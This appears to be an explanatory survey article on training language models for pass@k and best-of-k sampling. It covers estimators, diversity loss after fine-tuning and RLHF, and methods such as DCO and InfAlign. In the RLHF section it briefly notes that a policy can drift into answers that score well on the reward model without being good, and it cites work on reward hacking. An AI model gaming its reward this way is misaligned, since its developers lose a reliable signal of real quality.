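# When training for one good answer wastes the benefit of sampling many

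## What does it mean to judge a model by the best of its answers?

A large language model writes text in small pieces, called tokens, and picks each one at random according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers and users take advantage of this by asking many times and keeping the best result. For example, a programmer can have a model write a function a hundred times and keep a version that passes the tests. The usual training methods instead aim to make a single answer good on average. A model that does well on average may not do well when judged by the best of many answers, since it may give nearly the same answer every time.

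### Policies and post-training

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a policy whose action is a whole answer. Given a prompt x, the policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each possible answer y, including any reasoning the model writes before its conclusion. The model draws each answer one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how evenly probability is spread over the possible tokens. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely tokens, and at a higher one it picks unlikely tokens more often.

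The first version of the policy comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model is knowledgeable but hard to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a pretrained Llama model that was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A model that had gone through post-training answered in two sentences.

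Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It consists of supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and is scored on them. Both move the policy's probability from some answers to others.

The phrase "base model" means whatever model a given post-training run starts from. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Their base models for mathematics were plain pretrained models, while those for programming had already learned to follow instructions or had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model (distillation).

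### What the usual training maximises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single number r(x, y), an estimate of how much people would like it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over single answers drawn from the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one the run started from, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own answers. The number β sets how much this movement costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that wanders far enough can find answers that score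 well without being good.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, called the verifier, on tasks where a program can check the answer. The verifier might compare a final number with the known solution or run code against its tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As Yue and colleagues write it, the goal is again to maximize the expected reward of one sampled answer, which with these rewards is the probability that the answer is correct. Lambert, who helped coin the term in work on the open model Tülu 3, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to deploy this kind of training successfully.

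The KL penalty is optional here. Lambert says many developers of reasoning models removed it as training runs grew longer and the rewards became harder to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained without it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced with DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath model, is a common algorithm for RLVR. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward, so that answers can be judged against it. GRPO gets that estimate by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, which this text calls a rollout group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines each answer's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two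 answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one update can go. The original version of GRPO also includes a KL penalty. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group.

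GRPO draws many answers per prompt, but it doesn't train for the best of them. It uses the other answers in the group only as a baseline for judging each individual answer. A second correct answer gets exactly as much credit as the first, even though someone who needs only one correct answer has no use for the second.

### Counting success over several tries

The simplest measure of a model on problems whose answers can be checked is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k extends this to the probability that at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct, again averaged over problems.

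For one problem on which each answer is correct with probability p, a single try fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each try (p = 0.01), its chance of solving it at least once is 9.6% in ten tries, 63.4% in a hundred and 99.3% in five hundred. Many tries can therefore make success nearly certain on a problem the model rarely solves in one, as long as p is not zero.

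Pass@k is calculated for each problem and then averaged over problems, as Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) define it in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. The order matters. If two models both have a pass@1 of 50%, one might solve every problem half the time, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten tries, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@k therefore can't be calculated from pass@1 without knowing how the successes are spread across problems. Barakat and colleagues show that pass@1 alone gives only an upper limit on pass@k, which is the value the formula gives when p is the average success rate.

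The measure comes from work on generating computer code. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++, and reported its "success rate at B", the share of programs it got right within B trials. Using only the top-ranked translation gave a success rate of about 25%, and their best method raised it to 44.7% with 100 trials. Those trials were steps in a guided search, not independent samples.

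Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited pass@k to that group and applied it to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand, each with its own tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They also found that the best temperature depended on k. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one has to be right.

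Measuring pass@k takes some care, since nobody knows p. The obvious method is to draw k answers per problem and note whether any of them passes, but the resulting figure is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of answers (200, for values of k up to 100), counted the c correct ones and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers from the n that contain no correct one. Any k of the n answers are themselves k independent draws, so each selection fails with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all the selections leaves that expectation unchanged while removing much of the noise. This makes the estimator unbiased: over many repetitions it comes out neither too high nor too low.

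Chen and colleagues showed that estimating p as c/n and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. With p = 0.01, n = 200 and k = 100, the true value is 63.4%, but this method gives about 55% on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If just one of the 200 answers is correct, half of all possible selections of 100 include it, so the unbiased estimator gives 50%, while this method gives 39%.

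*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one of the generated samples solves. In one of its tests, on real software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On average, coverage after k samples equals pass@k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) instead uses the term average success rate, because "coverage" suggests that a model either can or cannot solve each problem. The objection is fair, and it is one reason to state k every time. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage is therefore informative about a model only at a number of samples that someone could realistically draw.

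### Who picks the winner

Pass@k gives credit if any of k sampled answers is correct, but a user still has to find the correct one. Best-of-k, called best-of-N in many papers, tries to find it by sampling k answers, scoring each one and returning the one with the highest score, without changing the model. If the scorer judges correctness perfectly, the success rate of best-of-k equals pass@k. With a weaker scorer it is lower, sometimes much lower.

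Majority voting needs no scorer. It ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one, which works for problems with short answers that a program can compare. It depends on p differently than pass@k does. On the problem with p = 0.01, five hundred samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, but that answer will lose the vote unless the wrong answers are spread very thinly across many different values. Lambert lists DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 among the models whose developers have used majority voting.

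For code, the selector is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. In 2025, Yue and colleagues used such tests to judge models on 279 LiveCodeBench problems dated between August 2024 and January 2025, and they considered it nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. For math problems written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean is equally strict and accepts or rejects each attempted proof automatically. Brown and colleagues used Lean in 2024 on 130 problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each.

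When no program can check which answers are correct, a reward model or another trained scorer can rank them. Lambert cites Anthropic's Claude 4 announcement and DeepSeek-GRM, both from 2025, as examples, and adds that as of 2026 the technique had not become common in openly documented recipes for reasoning models. The "Pro" tiers of some chat products, which apply extra computation to each query, often use related methods.

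The selector can also be a person who looks through a short list, which keeps k small. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) reported pass@k only for k = 1, 3 and 5, on the view that developers mainly use the top five outputs. Chen and colleagues pointed out that an autocomplete tool may show only one suggestion to avoid overwhelming the user. A sensible k thus depends heavily on who or what is checking, and results at k = 1,000 matter more to someone with a proof checker than to someone reading drafts.

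Even when answers are easy to check, the quality of a single answer still matters. Barakat and colleagues give three reasons: many deployments have tight limits on time and cost, some prompts have no reliable verifier, and a system that can retry still needs a dependable first answer to fall back on.

Tang and colleagues observe that training usually doesn't account for how anyone will later choose among the answers. The central question is when training for one good answer wastes the benefit of sampling many, and how much of that benefit is lost. If the loss is real, it also matters whether training directly for the best of k answers can prevent it, and how much worse that makes the answer for a user who asks only once.

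## Why can the best policy for one answer be a poor one for many?

On a single problem, raising p, the chance that a single answer is correct, always raises pass@k, so whatever helps with one answer also helps with many. If the training data determine which answer is correct, and the model can learn each prompt separately, the best policy gives the correct answer every time. It scores 100% at every k, so repeating the same answer doesn't lower its score.

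Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, prove that the model with the higher pass@1 on a single problem also has the higher pass@k, but that this can fail with two problems, because pass@k depends on how the successes are spread between them. In their example, one model always solves the first problem and never the second, while another solves each problem 10% of the time. The first model has the higher pass@1, 50% against 10%, but the second overtakes it at seven tries.

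A model that was always right would do best whether it was sampled once or many times, so the two goals conflict only when something prevents that. The model may be unsure which answer is right, which is enough to create a conflict even on a single question. The people judging may disagree, and Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that a policy that settles on the majority's favourite then makes extra samples redundant. Or an update that helps with one prompt may hurt another, because all prompts share the same model parameters.

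### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, A and B, and given everything the model has learned, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Whichever answer is right stays right for all k samples. We can picture this as a hundred questions, sixty with the answer A and forty with the answer B. Because the model can't tell them apart, it has to treat them all the same way.

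If the policy outputs A with probability p, a single sample is right with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Always outputting A therefore gives the best possible pass@1, 60%. But every further sample is also A, so pass@k is 60% for every k.

Now take two samples. If A is right, both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and if B is right, both miss it with probability p². The chance of success is

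0.6[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4[1 − p²] = 0.4 + 1.2p − p²

The slope, 1.2 − 2p, is zero at p = 0.6, where the chance of success is 0.76. For three samples, the chance of success is 1 − 0.6(1 − p)³ − 0.4p³, which peaks at about 0.88 when p is about 0.55.

| Samples (k) | Best probability of saying A | Success in k tries with that policy | Success in k tries if always saying A | Success of that policy in one try |
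|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% | 60% | 51% |
| 10 | 51% | 99.9% | 60% | 50% |

The last column shows what a user who asks only once would get. Compared with always saying A, the best policy for three tries is 28 percentage points better when the user takes all three tries and 9 points worse when the user takes only one.

### The general condition

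With more than two candidates, let q_i be the probability that answer i is the correct one and p_i the probability that the policy gives it. Then

pass@k = 1 − Σ q_i(1 − p_i)^k

Suppose the policy moves a little probability from answer j to answer i. Per unit moved, it gains k·q_i(1 − p_i)^(k−1) and loses k·q_j(1 − p_j)^(k−1). At the best policy no such move can help, so for k of 2 or more

q_i(1 − p_i)^(k−1) has the same value for every answer the policy uses

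This quantity is the probability that answer i is right and that k − 1 samples all miss it. The best policy samples an answer only if its q_i is larger than the shared value.

For any two answers the policy uses, the condition gives (1 − p_i)/(1 − p_j) = (q_j/q_i)^(1/(k−1)). As k grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, so the policy gives the two answers increasingly equal probabilities. It also starts to use less likely answers. With three candidates whose chances of being right are 60%, 30% and 10%, the best policy for two tries gives them probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%. These become 51%, 38% and 11% for four tries, and 36%, 34% and 30% for twenty.

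Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and prove upper and lower limits, both of which fall as k rises, on how much probability the best policy gives its most probable answer. Their proof assumes that the answers the policy gives more often are at least as likely to be correct, which they found to be roughly true of their trained model. The best policy spreads probability only across answers with a real chance of being right, and when k is small it leaves out most answers that are unlikely to be correct.

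Even the best policy sometimes repeats an answer, because its samples are independent. In the two-answer example, a pair with one A and one B always succeeds, but two independent samples from the best policy match 52% of the time, so the success rate is only 76%. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, calculate that if a policy spreads its answers over five kinds of solution, five independent samples will include all five kinds at most 3.84% of the time. They trained five small sets of extra weights on one shared model and drew one answer from each. This raised pass@5 on Sudoku puzzles from 74.2% to 80.3%, while making a single set of extra weights five times larger did not help.

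### Searching until something works

A related result applies when k is not fixed and the searcher keeps sampling until an answer passes. If answer i is right, finding it takes 1/p_i samples on average, so the expected number of samples is Σ q_i/p_i. This is smallest when each p_i is proportional to the square root of q_i.

Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, derived the square-root rule for security screening, where officers pick people at random for a closer look and keep no record of whom they have checked. He found that picking people in proportion to their probability of guilt works no better than picking everyone equally often, because officers keep returning to the same likely but innocent people. Suppose one candidate has a 50% chance of being the right one and fifty others have 1% each. Both methods need 51 looks on average.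 The square-root rule needs about 33 and uses only 12% of them on the leading candidate. A searcher who could cross off each candidate after one look would need about 14. Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020), in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, treat a more general version, in which the best distribution is even flatter when long searches count more heavily.

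Ordinary reinforcement learning can miss this entirely. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) set up a game in which a system guessed the item of clothing in a picture until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. During training the system could learn the label of every picture, so the best policy was to give that label every time. A standard algorithm called DQN learned to do this. On a new picture it either got the label right at once or repeated the same wrong guess on every turn. Two other versions did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of likelihood. DQN had no reason to learn to hedge, because the training data contained none of the uncertainty it met later. Ghosh and colleagues also derive the same square-root rule for a player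 with no memory of earlier guesses.

### Why more tries favour hard problems

The number of tries also affects which problems are worth improving on. The value of a small increase in p on one problem is the slope of its pass@k,

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Raising the chance p that a try succeeds helps on any one of the k tries only if the other k − 1 all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Since there are k tries to improve, a small gain in p has weight k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 1 this weight is always 1, so training for pass@1 gives equal weight to a percentage point gained on any problem.

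For k = 10, the weight is about 9.1 on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and about 0.02 on one that it solves half the time. It drops below 1 once the solve rate p passes about 23%. Going from 1% to 2% adds 8.7 percentage points to pass@10 on the first problem, while going from 50% to 51% adds less than 0.02 points on the second. *RSPO* (2025) notes that almost nothing is left to gain on a problem that the model already solves half the time. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the approximation that, when kp is much smaller than 1, a problem adds roughly kp to pass@k, compared with p to pass@1.

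Barakat and colleagues describe this as shifting training towards prompts with low success rates. On any one prompt, training for pass@k still pushes the policy in the same direction as training for pass@1, only harder or more gently. The weight can't help on a problem where p is exactly zero.

### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using supervised fine-tuning. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x) over the training examples, which falls as the model gives each example answer more probability. They trained Llama-3-8B, a plain pretrained model, on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and kept another 500 for testing. The model had to give the final answer without any reasoning.

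Pass@1 rose from 4.4% after one pass through the training data to 7.4% after four, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5% and pass@k for about 4,000 tries fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. Pass@16 rose slightly before falling, and went from 30.0% to 22.9% overall. A larger model with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. With thousands of tries at short final answers, some successes are probably lucky guesses, so these figures reflect how widely the model spread its guesses more than its mathematical ability.

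The cause appears to be overconfidence. Chen and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the answer it reached by picking the most likely token at each step. That probability kept rising during training, but only a small portion of the model's very confident answers were correct. Easy problems contributed to the problem. Early in the first pass, further training on problems of any difficulty would have improved the test loss for 256 tries. Near the end of that pass, training on the easiest problems would have made it worse, even though the model had not seen those problems before.

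Chen and colleagues describe minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set, but this is true only in the sense that a perfect fit achieves both. In the two-answer example, cross-entropy is lowest when the model says A 60% of the time, which is the best policy for two tries but not for one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the slope of log p, which is 1/p, equals the sum of the slopes of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, each divided by its k. Because this slope is larger when p is small, cross-entropy already gives extra weight to hard problems. The problem therefore seems to come less from the loss itself than from applying it repeatedly to a limited set of problems, each with a single answer that the model can memorise. However, the result for unseen easy problems suggests that repetition isn't the whole explanation.

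A low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee good coverage either. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) points out that even when the loss per token is modest, the loss over a whole answer grows with its length. A guarantee based on that total would require a number of tries that grows exponentially with length.

### A loss that limits confidence

The remedy Chen and colleagues propose, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), replaces −log p with

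−log(1 − (1 − p)^k)

where p is the probability of the example answer. This is the negative logarithm of the chance that the answer appears at least once in k samples. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = k·p(1 − p)^(k−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

F is close to 1 when p is tiny and falls quickly once p passes 1/k. For k = 256, it is about 0.58 at p = 1/256 and only 0.03 at p = 2%, so training almost stops raising the probability of an answer that 256 samples would very probably include anyway. For k = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives training losses from how a model will later be sampled and gets the same loss for pass@k.

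On MATH, models trained with DCO were less confident and did better with many samples per problem. The best model for a given number of samples was one trained for a similar number, and models trained for many samples did poorly with only a few.

The problem was much milder when the model wrote out its reasoning first. With cross-entropy, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one training pass to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. After five passes, an approximate version of DCO had a pass@64 of 64.3%, 3.4 points higher than cross-entropy, but its pass@1 was 2.1 points lower, at 7.8% against 9.9%. The large drops in the first experiment therefore don't reliably indicate what happens when models reason before answering.

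Chen and colleagues also tried theorem proving, where a proof checker can identify correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and gave it about 4,000 attempts at each problem in MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. The model trained with ordinary cross-entropy solved 37.4% of them, and the one trained with DCO solved 38.7%. Applying the confidence limit to each step of a proof instead of the whole proof gave 39.5% at the best setting and no improvement at some others. Five models, each trained with a different limit, together solved 43.6%, while the cross-entropy model solved 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. As with the Sudoku puzzles, sampling from several policies found solutions that more samples from a single policy did not.

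## What does RLHF lose when the best of several answers is served?

RLHF deals mainly with requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for advice or a summary, so best-of-k uses the reward model to choose among the answers. The KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy, which keeps training from simply moving it onto the top-scoring answer. The best change within that limit depends on how many answers users will draw.

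### The policy that RLHF aims for

For each prompt, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, and a higher reward multiplies that probability by a larger factor. For any two answers, the ratio of their probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model times exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards.

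Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.8. With β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. This rises to 88% with β = 0.1 and to more than 99.99% with β = 0.02. With a small β, the policy almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, even though the gap of 0.2 may be no larger than the reward model's usual error.

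If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model, so a rare answer stays rare even if it is as good as a common one. The objective does not reward variety itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts that goal, and developers have to tune it carefully.

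### Beating one answer and beating the best of four

Developers often judge RLHF by win rate, which here means the probability that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the reference model. The reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. We can rank each answer by its percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so an answer at the 80th percentile beats 80% of them.

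A policy that always answers very near the 80th percentile of the reference model's answers beats one reference answer 80% of the time. To beat the best of four reference answers, it has to beat all four, which happens with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. Drawing four answers from the trained policy doesn't help, because all four are about equally good. The reference model would win half of such contests against itself, so when both models get four tries, the trained policy does worse than the reference model.

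A very different policy might give an answer at the 99th percentile half the time and a terrible one the other half. One answer from it beats one reference answer only about 50% of the time. But four answers from it include at least one good one 94% of the time, and the best of them beats the best of four reference answers 90% of the time. Both policies are extreme, but they show how the two measures differ. The single-answer win rate is the policy's average percentile, while the best-of-four win rate depends mostly on how often the policy gives a top answer.

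### Training for the best-of-k win rate

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train a policy to maximise what they call the inference-time win rate, minus β times the KL divergence. For best-of-k, this win rate is how often the best of k answers from the policy beats the best of k from the reference model. The KL penalty applies to the policy itself, not to the distribution of winning answers, because people will also use the model in other ways.

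They also define a calibrated reward, C(x, y), as the share of the reference model's answers that y beats, with ties counting as half. This is the percentile from the example above.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF can solve the new problem if it uses a different reward. Let π* be the policy that does best on the new objective. It can only give answers that the reference model might also give, since otherwise the KL divergence would be infinite. Now define the reward

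R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and put it into the formula for the RLHF optimum. The exponential undoes the logarithm, π_ref cancels, and π* is left. The argument works for any method of choosing among answers. However, it only shows that a suitable reward exists, since nobody can write R down without already knowing π*.

To get further, they derive two equations that the best policy and its reward must satisfy together:

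π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

R(x, y) = ∂W/∂π(y | x), evaluated at π = π*

Here W is the inference-time win rate, and ∝ means equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second equation sets the reward for an answer to the rate at which W would rise if the policy gave that answer slightly more often. When users draw only one answer, this rate is the percentile C(x, y). With best-of-k, it also depends on the policy's other likely answers, since an answer is served only if it beats the other k − 1. One could alternate between the equations until they agree, but for a language model this would mean summing over every possible answer, with no guarantee of reaching the best policy.

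### Calibrate and transform

Percentiles make the problem manageable. If no two answers tie and each individual answer is very unlikely, the reference model's answers cover the scale from 0 to 1 evenly, whatever the prompt or the reward model. The right reward for an answer at percentile u then depends only on k and β, and a toy model whose "answers" are numbers between 0 and 1 is enough to find it. On this scale, the second equation becomes

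Φ(u) = −k² ∫ F(v)^(k−1) · v^(k−1) dv, with v running from u to 1

where Φ(u) is the transformed reward and F(v) is the probability that the policy's answer falls below percentile v. The slope of Φ at u is k² · F(u)^(k−1) · u^(k−1), which measures how much a slightly better answer is worth. For k = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere. For k = 4, with a policy that still matches the reference model, it is 16u^6, so a small improvement near the top is worth 64 times as much as the same improvement at the median.

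Balashankar and colleagues solved these equations numerically and found that a much simpler reward, exp(10u), did almost as well for best-of-4. For best-of-2, exp(5u) was better.

Putting this into practice requires changing only the reward. Before training, they sampled 100 answers to each training prompt from the reference model and scored them. During training, they calculated the share u of those 100 answers that each new answer beat, and gave PPO exp(10u) as the reward. A hundred samples can't separate an answer at the 99.5th percentile from one at the 99.9th, and this limitation matters more as k grows. The same method works when the worst of k answers matters, using a transformation that puts the weight on the lowest percentiles.

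### Why copying best-of-k falls short

A more obvious idea is to train a policy to imitate best-of-k. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, and Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, fine-tune a model so that its single answers follow the same distribution as the winners of best-of-k. If this succeeds, the user gets best-of-k quality while the model generates only one answer.

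On the percentile scale, distilling best-of-k is the same as running RLHF with log u as the reward. As Balashankar and colleagues note, this is nearly the best choice for the single-answer win rate, and using u itself is the best. Their formula for the best-of-k win rate against the reference model,

1 − k ∫ F(u)^k · u^(k−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

shows what happens when users draw several answers from the trained policy. The table compares three rewards for k = 4. In each row β takes the value that makes the KL divergence about 0.64, the amount that a perfectly distilled best-of-4 policy uses.

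| Reward for an answer at percentile u | Win rate, one answer against one | Win rate, best of four against best of four |
|---|---|---|
| u | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| log u (distilled best-of-4) | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| exp(10u) | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The distilled policy is far better for best-of-4 than the one that always answers near the 80th percentile, although both have a single-answer win rate of 80%. The best of four answers from it is like the best of sixteen from the reference model. But much of its limited movement away from the reference model goes toward avoiding bad answers, which best-of-4 would discard anyway. Only 6% of its answers fall in the bottom half of the reference model's range, and 34% fall in the top tenth. With exp(10u), 23% fall in the bottom half and 50% in the top tenth. The extra bad answers from exp(10u) rarely hurt a user who draws four, but a user who draws one loses six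 percentage points of win rate.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, using Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. They compared it with ordinary RLHF using PPO, two methods of distilling best-of-k (BOND and BonBon), and IPO, which directly optimises the single-answer win rate. At similar KL divergence, the method's best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The exp(10u) reward did best, as the toy model predicted, and on helpfulness it also beat the competing methods at k = 2 and k = 32.

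These are the largest gains, not averages. A larger reward model judged the contests in place of people, and it agreed with human choices about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with each other on these tasks.

### Training with the selector included

InfAlign's derivation assumes that the score used to pick the winner is also the quantity to maximise. Real scorers make mistakes, and *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) accounts for them when training on checkable problems in mathematics and code. In its main method for mathematics, the policy writes k answers, a trained scorer picks one, and a check against the known solution determines whether the pick earns a reward. If the pick is correct, training makes that answer more likely and makes answers that the scorer would have ranked above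 it less likely. If the pick is wrong, training makes that answer less likely and the higher-ranked answers more likely.

Training Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for best-of-32 raised its best-of-32 accuracy on 500 held-out problems from the MATH dataset from 26.8% to 30.8%, and its accuracy with one answer from about 22% to 26%. Another version used the known solution both to pick the answer and to reward it. This raised pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples is correct, from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. Before training, 32 samples contained a correct answer 60% of the time, but the scorer picked a correct one less than half as often.

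The best version trained for many tries raised pass@16 on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%, but that drop is about three problems, which is weak evidence by itself. The larger Gemma 9B showed the same overall pattern on mathematics.

Chow and colleagues also compared their method with simple forms of distillation, fine-tuning the 2B model on its own samples. For example, they trained it on the sample the scorer ranked highest out of 16, or on the majority answer. All of the distilled models beat the original at best-of-k, but none matched the model trained directly for best-of-k.

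Balashankar and colleagues object that this objective has no KL penalty, so nothing in it preserves the model's other abilities. Chow and colleagues did add a penalty in their experiments for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy, but this restrains the model less than a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference would.

### Does RLHF make answers less varied?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied. It compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF, sampling 16 summaries per post for 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed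 no meaningful difference. Initial tests on instruction following also showed none, possibly because the measures suit short texts better.

Kirk and colleagues then tried a stronger KL penalty to see whether it would restore variety, but quality and variety both fell. This is puzzling because the optimal RLHF policy returns to the reference model when β is large enough. The trained policies were probably some way from that optimum. Kirk and colleagues suggested that a model with only supervised fine-tuning may be preferable when someone will choose among many samples.

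More recent work also finds a loss but attributes less of it to RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models, through each training stage on 15 tasks. Olmo 3's preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the change in variety of meaning among answers to the same prompt, as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

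| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider mix. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when variety disappears. The comparison isn't a clean test, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model. Still, the preference stage removed little from a model that had already lost most of its variety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also attributes lost variety to supervised fine-tuning, in which small datasets lead a model to overfit their most common patterns.

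Changing the training method may reduce this loss. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that its method produced answers 16.7% more varied than those from standard RLHF for Gemma 2B and 6.2% more varied for Gemma 7B.

Other researchers question whether the loss is harmful. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) for the view that post-training mostly removes bad answers. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models are more varied when only high-quality answers are counted. If this is right, best-of-k loses little, because it would have discarded the bad answers anyway.

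To test this, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained, so most of it was a real narrowing of the correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another.

Training also improved quality and reduced variety in creative writing, where answers can't be sorted into correct and incorrect. An automated judge preferred stories by the fully trained Think and Instruct models to those by the pretrained model more than 97% of the time. But among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, so someone choosing from the 16 would have better stories but only two or three distinct options.

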